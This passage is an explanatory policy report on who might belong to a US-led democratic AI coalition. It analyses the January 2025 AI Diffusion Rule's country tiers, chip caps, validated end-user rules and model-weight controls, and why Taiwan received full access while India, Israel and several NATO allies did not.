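# Who Belongs in a Democratic AI Coalition? US Allies, Taiwan, India and the Gulf Monarchies

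## What is a democratic AI coalition, and what would membership mean?

A democratic AI coalition is a proposed bloc of states, led by the United States, that would keep ahead of China and other rivals in advanced artificial intelligence and share the benefits among its members. No treaty has created one, but the idea appears in essays and think-tank reports, and parts of it have appeared in American policy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set limits on chip exports by tiers of countries, and in December 2025 Washington launched Pax Silica, a non-binding grouping on AI and semiconductor supply chains. Supporters of such a bloc disagree about which countries belong in it and what membership would mean. A state might get chips without a vote, or take on duties without getting much in return.

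### What the United States can grant or withhold

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute, the processing power used to train and run a model, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict because, once they are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, and a chip that is busy with one user's work cannot do another's. Anyone who wants to run a large computation must own chips or rent time on them from a cloud company, which can cut off the renter's access. Officials can also count chips, and the data centers that hold large numbers of them are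 hard to hide because of their size and electricity use.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to classify. A developer can keep them secret while customers use the model over the internet, and can end that service at any time. But weights are stored in a file, and a thief or licensee with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train, perhaps a few dozen, as Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024. Nobody can reliably get the copy back.

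US control over AI chips comes from a supply chain with very few suppliers, many of them foreign. Four US companies (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) lead in designing the chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC of Taiwan makes their processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute and that the United States has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country.

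Washington can reach the foreign links of this chain through law. Its "foreign direct product" rule applies American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology or software. The United States produces a fairly small share of the world's semiconductors but, as Corporate Compliance Insights points out, it supplies much of the know-how and design software, which makes the rule powerful. Between 2020 and 2024, for example, the German company Bosch shipped about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and its affiliates without the required American license. Bosch reached a settlement with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls.

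American power over chips depends partly on allies as well as on law, which is one reason a coalition looks attractive. Washington coordinated its October 2022 controls on chips and chipmaking equipment with the Netherlands and Japan, as the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes.

### What an export license is

An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given recipient. BIS issues licenses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to BIS's *About Licensing*, an exporter finds the item's classification number and then checks the destination country, the recipient and the intended use, any of which can trigger a license requirement. The chip rules also cover a company in an unrestricted country if its headquarters or ultimate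 parent is in a restricted one.

A license exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a license if the shipment meets stated conditions. Where no exception applies, the exporter's chances depend largely on BIS's stated policy for reviewing applications. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny licenses for high-performance AI chips going to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China and Macau* (2026) describes how BIS then moved some of those chips to case-by-case review under strict conditions. The chips still needed a license, but applicants had a better chance of getting one. Export rules therefore allow several grades of access between free trade and refusal, and a government that builds a coalition out of them can have as many grades of membership.

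### The entente strategy

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a coalition in a few paragraphs of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organization RAND.

Amodei does not think AI inherently favors democracy. He worries that it may favor autocracy, because it promises better propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that autocracies cannot overpower them and so that they can prevent human rights abuses inside autocracies. He defines "powerful AI" as systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, running in millions of copies.

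In the strategy Amodei describes, a coalition of democracies secures the AI supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and semiconductor equipment. It uses the resulting clear lead, which may be only temporary, to achieve military superiority (the "stick"). It also offers the benefits of powerful AI (the "carrot") to a widening group of countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries grow isolated, until they too are better off giving up the competition and accepting the benefits. He thinks that if all goes well, democracies could make a temporary lead last.

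Amodei names no members and offers no test of what counts as a democracy. He also does not require the countries that receive the coalition's benefits to be democracies. They have to support its strategy, and even its worst adversaries can eventually accept this bargain. Read literally, the essay lets an autocracy receive benefits while remaining outside the coalition. But an autocrat might have reason to refuse, because Amodei also hopes that democracies will supply information and AI services that autocracies cannot block, and that dissidents will use them against repressive governments.

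The "benefits" might be medicines, finished AI services, chips or model weights, and Amodei does not say who would set the terms of the exchange. He presents the whole proposal as his "current guess". The physicist Max Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* rejects the strategy as fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Tegmark disputes whether to seek the lead at all, so agreement on a list of members would not resolve his objection.

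### Earlier proposals for a technology alliance

Lists of members existed before the essay. Two appeared in October 2020, when AI was one issue among several and the most pressing dispute with China was over fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks.

*Common Code* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed an alliance of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union as a non-voting member. To qualify, a country needed a large economy, broad capabilities in important technologies, and a commitment to liberal democratic values, the rule of law and human rights. CNAS thought India was the logical candidate for a later, modest expansion. The alliance would have no formal treaty, and each member country would have one vote, with decisions made by consensus.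 One of its first tasks would be to align controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China.

*Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) proposed the other list, a "T-12" of countries with top technology sectors, advanced economies and a commitment to liberal democracy. The twelve were Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group would grow to around 20 within five years, with Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa among the candidates.

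Eight countries are on both lists. India is a founder on one and a possible later member on the other, although the membership criteria are worded almost identically. Neither list includes Taiwan among the founders, even though TSMC is based there. The T-12 article describes Taiwan as a useful later participant whose unusual status would require some creative diplomacy. The same article criticizes the G-20, the forum of large economies, for including "illiberal states", and names Saudi Arabia as one of four.

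The Atlantic Council's *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* (2022) returned to the idea, proposing joint investment in innovation and common rules that fit democratic values. Prospects for transatlantic cooperation have since worsened. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (April 2026) judged that a grand strategic agreement on AI between Europe and the United States was out of reach for now, though a "club" of the EU, the United States and like-minded democracies might work later.

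Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official and an early critic of the T-10 and T-12 schemes, argued in *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?*, written after the 2020 US election, that the design of such a group should depend on its purpose. A group meant to deny China critical technology should concentrate on intelligence, security partnerships and export controls, while diplomacy matters more if the aim is to advance democratic norms. He doubted that one body could do both well, a difficulty that later versions inherited. He also noted that a small club of rich democracies would leave out "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, which are in regions where China competes for influence.

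### Five things membership can mean

Membership can mean buying chips, hosting large data centers, using or holding frontier models (the most capable of their day), taking part in decisions, or accepting duties such as export controls on China. Proposals often don't distinguish between these.

If a country can buy chips, its companies either get export licenses or do not need them, perhaps up to a cap. Washington has the most leverage before delivery. Once the buyer has the chips, Washington has to rely on the conditions it attached to the sale and on the buyer's wish for the next shipment.

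Hosting differs from buying because a country can have a data center on its soil without owning anything in it. The biggest cloud companies own most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The host government gets the investment and has physical and legal power over the site, while an American firm may decide who uses the machines. The size of the site also matters. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that drew dozens of megawatts, while the campus announced for Abu Dhabi in May 2025 is to reach five gigawatts, roughly a hundred times as much.

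For models, the distinction is between using one and holding its weights. A developer can close the account through which a foreign ministry or hospital uses a frontier model, but a government that holds the weights can keep running the model even if relations worsen. Being able to train such a model at home is a further step, which American strategists want to restrict. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) proposes keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and supplying other partners with compute below that level.

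Shared decisions are the rarest of the five. *Common Code* proposed giving every member state a vote, but BIS decides on export licenses, and foreign governments can lobby it but have no vote.

Membership would bring duties. Harold (2025), in *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, a RAND study, recommends that South Korea and the United States shut Chinese AI firms out of their markets, restrict China's access to advanced AI inputs and tighten security at universities and laboratories. That is a lot to ask of South Korea, which trades heavily with China. One reason a government might agree is that it has little hope of keeping up in AI alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and that no coalition of middle powers could match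 that spending.

The 2025 CNAS report proposes very different terms for six partner countries. It recommends that Washington treat Australia and the United Kingdom as trusted partners at the frontier and negotiate tailored arrangements with India and Brazil. For the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, it proposes secure data centers, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in compute. The two Gulf monarchies could not have met the criteria that CNAS set for its alliance in 2020.

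### Four tests of membership

A coalition also needs membership criteria. The proposals and policies so far draw on four: form of government, treaty alliance with the United States, place in the supply chain, and willingness to exclude China.

Form of government is the test that makes the coalition democratic, but the test is vague. *Common Code* and the T-12 article both use commitment to liberal democracy as a criterion, but neither sets a threshold for deciding doubtful cases.

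A mutual defense treaty with the United States is an easier criterion to check, but it does not track democracy very well. India and Taiwan hold competitive elections but have no such treaty. Turkey is in NATO, yet the T-12 article grouped it with Saudi Arabia as illiberal.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are close to indispensable to the AI supply chain, and would be under any form of government. A membership test based on supply chain role becomes much looser if electricity and capital count as well as chips and machines, because a state with no semiconductor industry can then qualify by funding and powering data centers.

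Willingness to exclude China depends on a government's conduct, so an autocracy can meet this criterion while a democracy fails it. In 2020 Canada and South Korea, which appear on both lists of founders, were still considering Huawei equipment for their 5G networks despite American pressure. The United States also has trouble meeting the criterion. It asks partners to coordinate export controls and screen investments, but lets Nvidia sell H200s, which are powerful AI chips, to China in return for a 25 percent fee. CEPA's *Pax Silica* quotes Pablo Chavez of CNAS as saying this "reads as selective accommodation".

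## How did the AI Diffusion Rule sort the world?

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 13, 2025 put every country into one of three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. BIS released it a week before President Joe Biden left office as an "interim final rule", which takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of its terms and until January 15, 2026 to meet some of its data center security standards. Exporters never had to comply with the full system because BIS told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports. The rule is still useful evidence about coalition membership because American officials had to decide how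 much compute each kind of partner should have, and on what terms, in order to write it.

### What the rule was for and what it controlled

In the rule's preamble, BIS describes advanced AI models as dangerous in the wrong hands because they could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, strengthen cyberattacks and support mass surveillance. BIS also expects large benefits, for example in health care and education, if trusted users run the models under secure conditions. In its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS promised models and large chip clusters to foreign buyers who accepted certain safety and security measures. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the release that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied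 countries. A White House fact sheet quoted by ML Strategies gave a more commercial goal, "that the world's AI runs on American rails".

These goals are hard to achieve together. A country that can buy chips freely may pass them on to China or train its own frontier model, but refusing to sell them gives it a reason to look for another supplier.

Before the rule, American exporters could send advanced AI chips to many countries without a license. BIS now required a license for every destination, but created exceptions that restored much of that freedom. The requirement covered chips above a performance threshold and computers containing them. Chips below the threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward the caps, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). One exception covered powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, including most gaming hardware. Another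 let private firms outside the arms-embargoed countries receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them. BIS also extended its foreign direct product rule to apply the license requirement to chips made in Taiwan and shipped anywhere.

### The three groups

A supplement to the rule lists the favored destinations, which commentators called Tier 1 (BIS, 2025). It names 18 foreign destinations: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). Some sources, including Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions on AI Technologies* (2025), count 19 because the list also includes the United States. BIS presumably included it so that American companies and sites would qualify under several provisions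 that depend on whether a company has its headquarters in a listed destination, or on what share of its chips it keeps in listed destinations.

Companies from Tier 1 could receive any number of chips in Tier 1 without a license. The buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising that, without BIS approval, it would not pass the chips to companies from outside Tier 1 or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced closed models.

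Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the states in Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) lists them, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and smaller states such as Eritrea, Haiti and Zimbabwe. The list also includes Cyprus, a member of the European Union. BIS kept its existing policy of presumptively denying licenses for Tier 3.

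Every other country was in Tier 2, including Switzerland, Israel, Poland, India, Brazil, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Yemen. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS said that Tier 1 governments had adopted measures against diversion (the resale or transfer of chips to forbidden users) and that their firms could be expected to use advanced AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies. Neither criterion is a test of democracy, and how BIS applied them to Taiwan, India and NATO's eastern members was contentious.

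As in the older chip rules, where a company was headquartered mattered as well as where it operated. A data center in Germany could not use the Tier 1 exception if its owner was headquartered in India, a Tier 2 country.

### How a Tier 2 country could get chips

BIS set its limits in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so chips that calculate at different precisions can be compared. Most commentators convert TPP into Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip when BIS wrote the rule. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, equates the country cap of 790 million TPP with 49,901 H100s. That is about 15,831 TPP per H100, and the same rate can be used to convert the other limits.

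| Route | Limit in TPP | Calculation | H100 equivalents | Counts toward the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 26,900,000 ÷ 15,831 | about 1,700 | No |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 790,000,000 ÷ 15,831 | about 49,900 | Yes |
| Country cap after an agreement between governments | up to 1,580 million | 2 × 790,000,000 ÷ 15,831 | about 99,800 | Yes |
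| National validated end user, end of 2025, per company per country | 1,582.5 million | 1,582,500,000 ÷ 15,831 | about 99,960 | No |
| National validated end user, 2027, per company per country | 5,064 million | 5,064,000,000 ÷ 15,831 | about 319,900 | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7 percent of the company's own total in any one Tier 2 country | depends on the company | depends on the company | No |

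Small orders needed no license. The buyer certified that it had not used up its allowance for the year, and the seller sent BIS a copy of the certification. BIS counted subsidiaries' purchases toward their ultimate parent company's allowance, so a firm could not get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. A university or a bank could probably have met its needs this way without dealing with an export official.

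A company that wanted more had to apply for a license. BIS presumed approval until the chips licensed for a country since the start of 2025 reached the country's cap of 790 million TPP, and after that its policy was to refuse. The cap covered 2025 through 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027 for more. Every Tier 2 country had the same cap, so Luxembourg's allowance was as large as India's. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian think tank IDSA, found the methods and variables behind the allocations unclear.

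A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100 percent by giving assurances to Washington. Even a doubled cap would have been lower than the amount of compute the rule eventually allowed a single company with special status.

That status was called "national validated end user". BIS would approve a company in advance to run data centers in one named country, and the company could import chips up to its own ceiling. The ceiling started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, about 40,000 H100s, and rose in steps to eight times that amount in 2027. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS designed the schedule to keep these companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed to train the most advanced models. Because the ceiling applied per company, a country with two approved firms could in principle have had about 640,000 H100s by 2027, on top of its national cap.

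An approved company had to be free of ties to the militaries and military intelligence services singled out in American export rules, and show that it no longer depended on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese firms. It had to report its chips and customers to BIS twice a year. Its server rooms could have no windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The company also needed a credible plan for respecting human rights, or a record of doing so, and could not let its chips support censorship, unlawful surveillance or the "repression of democracy". This democratic language restricted how companies used their chips, but a firm from an autocracy could still apply.

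The text is not quite consistent about the role of the company's government. One passage says assurances between governments "may be sought" before BIS grants national status, but the attached guidelines require an arrangement between the two governments for eligibility. Either government could later end the arrangement, and BIS could then withdraw the company's status.

### Where American and allied companies could build

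Companies headquartered in Tier 1 were eligible for a more generous status, "universal validated end user," which let them build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3 with a single authorization. They had to meet much the same security conditions as national validated end users, and their chips did not count against the host country's cap. BIS set no fixed ceiling on their chips but limited the share they could place abroad.

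At least 75 percent of the company's AI compute had to stay in Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent could go to any single Tier 2 country. A company headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its compute there. These percentages applied to the chips owned by the whole corporate group. An American cloud company with the equivalent of two million H100s would have had to keep at least one million in the United States, and could have placed up to 500,000 across Tier 2, with no more than 140,000 in any one country. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in American export rules for such a requirement on where companies keep their computing power.

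A Tier 2 country could therefore host many more American-owned chips than it could buy for its own companies. Harithas expected the rule to drive Tier 2 demand toward American cloud companies, and thought leaving would be costly for customers once they had adapted their data, software and staff to an American provider.

### The control on model weights

For the first time, BIS also required a license to export the weights of some AI models. The requirement applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS used a compute threshold because it considers training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's capability. Harithas puts models such as GPT-4 at around 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

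The rule exempted published model weights, however capable the model. It also exempted closed models trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best published model, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved.

BIS would presumptively deny a license for these weights to any company from outside Tier 1. A company from Tier 1 could move them without a license to a secure site anywhere outside Tier 3. An American developer could therefore have stored a controlled model in its own data center in India and served Indian customers from it, while an Indian company would probably not have received a license to hold the same model. The conditions for validated end users expressly allowed customers in Tier 2 to use the model over the internet.

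The control also covered the weights of closed models trained abroad without American involvement, if the developer used chips subject to American export rules. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this, because it was unclear how foreign developers would learn that Washington claimed jurisdiction over their models, or whether they would accept the claim.

Validated end users needed permission from BIS to train a controlled model in Tier 2, even in their own data centers. They could adapt an existing one there if the extra training took no more than a quarter of the operations used to train the original.

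### A worked example: 100,000 H100s in a Tier 2 country

Suppose a Tier 2 country wants a data center with 100,000 H100s. Harithas puts the price of 50,000 at roughly $1.25 billion, so the chips alone would cost about $2.5 billion. Their combined rating is 100,000 × 15,831, or about 1,583 million TPP, twice the country cap.

A local firm would need 59 years to fill the building through small orders alone, at 1,700 chips a year. Ordinary licenses could supply at most half of the chips, and only if no other buyer in the country had used any of the cap. If the country doubled its cap through an agreement with Washington, the limit would rise to 1,580 million TPP, about 200 chips short of what the building needs. The firm could cover that gap with a small order, but it would have used the whole cap, leaving nothing for other license applicants in the country until after 2027.

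National status would suit the firm better. The ceiling for the last quarter of 2025 was 1,582.5 million TPP, about 40 chips short of what the project needed. In the first quarter of 2026 it rose to 1,899 million, or roughly 120,000 H100s, which is more than enough for the whole project. The country would also keep its cap for other buyers. The firm would have to remove the relevant Chinese equipment, meet the security standards and probably wait for its government to reach an arrangement with Washington. BIS committed to deciding complete applications for universal status within 30 days, "as appropriate", but set no deadline for national ones.

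If an American cloud company builds the site, the answer depends on how many chips it already has, because the 100,000 new ones may make up at most 7 percent of its total. A company with universal status could go ahead without a separate license if it had at least about 1.43 million H100 equivalents, counting the new ones (100,000 ÷ 0.07), met the 75 and 50 percent rules, and gave BIS 180 days' notice of the new site. A company with 500,000 in total could place only 35,000 in the country. It could add chips in Tier 1 until it met the percentage limits, or apply for national status, which Arnold & Porter say was open to Tier 1 companies "with certain limitations".

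A local firm and an American company could also divide the work. The owner of the chips had to apply for status, so the local firm could build a data center and lease it to the American company, which would install its own machines. If the local firm operated those machines, it would need a validated status too. Harithas thought many Tier 2 developers would lease out their data centers, because they borrow heavily to build and cannot let a finished one sit empty while they wait for approval.

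Under any of these arrangements, the country would have 100,000 H100s on its soil, but no validated operator could use them to train a frontier model without permission from BIS. The chips would have been powerful enough to train one. An H100, rated at 15,831 TPP, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40 percent of their peak would pass 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The caps alone would therefore not have prevented frontier training in Tier 2, and the ban depended on what operators promised and what BIS could inspect.

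### The case for the rule

The older controls had gaps that a cap could help close. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS found that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed. Chinese customers could also rent computing power from data centers abroad without importing anything. Officials cannot track every chip after delivery, so the rule reduced the number of spare chips in countries where diversion was most likely. Only companies that had agreed to inspections and reports could take on large projects.

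Harithas's figures for Malaysia show why officials were worried. The country's data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and he expected ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of that. If those leases included advanced chips, a Chinese company could have used them without any entering China.

Smugglers could still have diverted chips through small orders. Thirty unrelated companies, each buying its full allowance, could together have imported as many chips in one year as the country cap allowed in three. BIS required notice before any small-order shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, but it relied on buyers to certify their own totals. A smuggler using shell companies would have had to file more paperwork but might have succeeded.

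Defenders also argued for keeping frontier training in the United States and among its allies. In the RAND paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) describes the rule as using compute as leverage over how AI spreads. Companies that want the best chips accept American security terms, and the largest clusters stay where Washington has legal power or close partners. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, answered critics who called the rule too broad by saying it focused on "the most advanced AI models and the largest compute clusters", Good Morning America reported.

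The rule made advanced chips easier to buy in some Tier 2 countries. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a license for any advanced chip, but could now place small orders without one. Harithas thought the UAE would welcome the clarity and was well placed to win national status for its companies.

### Objections to the rule's design

Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, attacked the rule on the day of its release. The company said BIS was restricting technology already found in gaming computers and threatening innovation around the world. The rule's exception for chips not meant for data centers addresses much of the complaint about gaming. The worry about innovation was common in the industry. MeriTalk reported executives' warnings that the rule would derail progress in AI, along with Raimondo's statement that it would not stifle innovation or American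 leadership.

Israel and Yemen had the same cap, and Oracle's *America Last* (2025) complained that the rule treated them alike. But BIS could double the cap of a government that gave assurances, and could add requirements for national status based on a location's risks, so an Israeli applicant would very likely have fared better than a Yemeni one. Oracle also had money at stake. Harithas notes that the company planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and would probably have exceeded the 7 percent limit there.

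Oracle's difficulty points to a bias in the percentage limits. A company with a bigger total could build a bigger data center in any one country, so the rule gave the largest cloud companies an advantage over smaller American and foreign rivals. According to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the rule arguably made deployment abroad easier for some American companies, mainly Microsoft, Google and Amazon. BIS could have avoided the bias by giving every company the same fixed number of chips per country, but then a small company could have moved most of its chips abroad, which the rule was meant to prevent.

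The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objected to dividing the world at all. It predicted that a small group of countries would dominate the rest, and argued that the rule might achieve the opposite of what its drafters intended. Defenders replied that the limits would affect few countries, because the United States and Tier 1 already had more than three-quarters of AI data center capacity. Harithas answered that this overlooked countries with serious plans to build capacity, including Malaysia, India, Indonesia and the Gulf states. He also thought that telling a country it may not try was much more insulting than telling it that it would never win. The cap of 50,000 H100s was small compared with some of those plans. If each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 50,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, or 2 percent of the capacity planned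 for Malaysia.

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that the rule would significantly damage America's position unless the Trump administration reversed or revised it. That depended partly on whether the restricted countries could get chips elsewhere, and in early 2025 China was not ready to supply them. Harithas put Huawei's AI chips one to two generations behind Nvidia's and cited a projection that China would make 1.8 million of them by the end of the year, while American companies would install 14.3 million faster ones in the United States alone. Most of the Chinese chips would go to Chinese users. But he expected the gap to narrow, and he did not think Tier 2 countries would have to choose between Washington and Beijing, since they might cooperate on a less advanced supply of chips and software that neither could cut off. A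 coalition would find this gradual shift harder to deal with than an open break, because its partners would keep buying American chips while they prepared to do without them.

Harithas also objected that the caps would tighten on their own as chips improved. The 790 million TPP that covered about 50,000 H100s would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or 13,000 GB300s. These counts overstate the loss, because the smaller number of newer chips has the same rated performance. But a fixed amount of compute does become a smaller share of what the leaders have each year. The ceilings for national status rose every quarter until the start of 2027, then stayed level for that year, and BIS planned to review the allocations annually for the years after that. BIS also intended Tier 2 to fall somewhat behind, so Harithas and the rule's drafters disagreed less about this effect than about whether other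 governments would tolerate it.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the weight control's exemptions made it largely symbolic, because anyone could still download models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. But BIS could hardly have recalled files that were already public, and the control still protected closed models that were ahead of the open ones. Harithas was more concerned that the rule gave Tier 2 developers a reason to join the open-source community, where Chinese companies were among the most active contributors. A Tier 2 developer that trained an advanced model on American chips could escape the license requirement by publishing the weights.

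## Why did Taiwan get full access while India and several NATO allies did not?

BIS called the Tier 1 places "low-risk destinations" in the rule's preamble, but it never explained its list country by country or published an assessment of any government against its two criteria, which covered diversion and the use of AI. It also conceded that chips and models can be stolen or diverted even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. Tier 1 was therefore a judgment about whose risks Washington would accept, and outsiders can only infer from the list how officials made that judgment.

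### Testing the list

The ten cases in the table show how hard it is to find one principle behind the tiers. The democracy scores come from *Freedom in the World 2024*, the current edition when BIS wrote the rule. In it, the Washington organization Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100. The Country Groups are older EAR lists. Exporters can send more kinds of sensitive goods without an individual license to A:5 countries than to A:6 countries.

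| Destination | Mutual defense treaty with the US | Freedom House rating | Country Group, January 2025 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | No (ended in 1980) | 94, Free | A:6 | 1 |
| South Korea | Yes | 83, Free | A:5 | 1 |
| Ireland | No (neutral) | 97, Free | A:5 | 1 |
| Poland | Yes (NATO) | 80, Free | A:5 | 2 |
| Portugal | Yes (NATO) | 96, Free | A:5 | 2 |
| Switzerland | No (neutral) | 96, Free | A:5 | 2 |
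| Israel | No | 74, Free | A:6 | 2 |
| Singapore | No | 48, Partly Free | A:6 | 2 |
| India | No | 66, Partly Free | A:5 | 2 |
| UAE | No | 18, Not Free | Neither | 2 |

Democracy was at most a minimum requirement for Tier 1. Freedom House rated all 18 foreign destinations in the tier Free, and none scored below South Korea's 83. But it rated more than 80 countries Free, and BIS left most of them out of Tier 1. Poland scored only three points below South Korea, whose president had declared martial law six weeks before BIS released the rule. South Korean lawmakers overturned the decree within hours, which may have reassured Washington. Still, a list based on the quality of democracy would have included Portugal and Switzerland, which both scored higher than Taiwan.

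A defense treaty is a better guide to who got in. Of the 18 countries with full access, 15 have a working defense treaty with the United States. The exceptions are Taiwan, neutral Ireland, and New Zealand, toward which Washington suspended its treaty obligations in the 1980s. But many treaty allies were left out. BIS put 19 of America's 31 NATO allies in Tier 2, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Turkey and the three Baltic states, along with two Asian treaty allies, the Philippines and Thailand.

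Supply chain roles explain why Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands got full access. But New Zealand also got full access without a significant chip industry, and Israel was placed in Tier 2 even though Intel makes processors and Nvidia designs much of its networking equipment there.

If access had depended on willingness to exclude China, the list would have been quite different, with India above Germany. India kept Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021. Germany still had Huawei equipment in its 5G networks when BIS wrote the rule, and had given operators until 2029 to finish replacing the most sensitive parts.

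BIS's own criterion, measures against diversion, is narrower. It fits Singapore and the UAE, trading hubs through which all kinds of goods pass to other countries. It fits Taiwan less well. In October 2024, TSMC learned that a chip it had made for another customer had turned up in a Huawei AI processor, and Taiwan did not put Huawei on its own export control list until June 2025. BIS had also treated some of these countries the opposite way only six weeks before the chip rule. In December 2024, it exempted 33 countries, including Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, from new controls on foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but not Taiwan or South Korea. The two rules had different purposes, but it is hard to see how Poland's export controls could be good enough for chipmaking machines and not for chips.

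The Tier 1 list most closely matches a group often called the "Fourteen Eyes", which the two official criteria do not mention. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe it as 14 countries whose agencies share signals intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and nine western European states. All 14 are on the Tier 1 list. Intelligence ties would explain why New Zealand and Norway were in Tier 1, and why Spain was but Portugal was not. The match does not prove that officials used such ties as a criterion, because the 14 are long-standing Western partners and officials might have chosen the same countries based on some other kind of trust.

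Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Finland and Ireland are the only countries on the list outside the intelligence group. The three Asian countries have strong claims because of their chip industries. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and is home to Nokia, one of Huawei's main competitors in network equipment.

Ireland probably got full access more for business reasons than for security ones, since it is neutral and has very small armed forces. Google, Microsoft and Meta run their European operations from Dublin, and data centers used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023. If BIS had put Ireland in Tier 2, an American cloud company with universal status could have kept no more than 7 percent of its AI compute there. But Switzerland is also a rich, neutral democracy where American technology companies have large offices, and nothing BIS published explains why it didn't get full access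 too.

Close security ties and importance to the chip industry best explain the list. The chosen countries are all democracies, but so are Portugal and Switzerland, which were left out. Israel's exclusion is hard to explain on almost any reading, given how closely it works with American intelligence agencies and chip companies.

### The complaints from Europe

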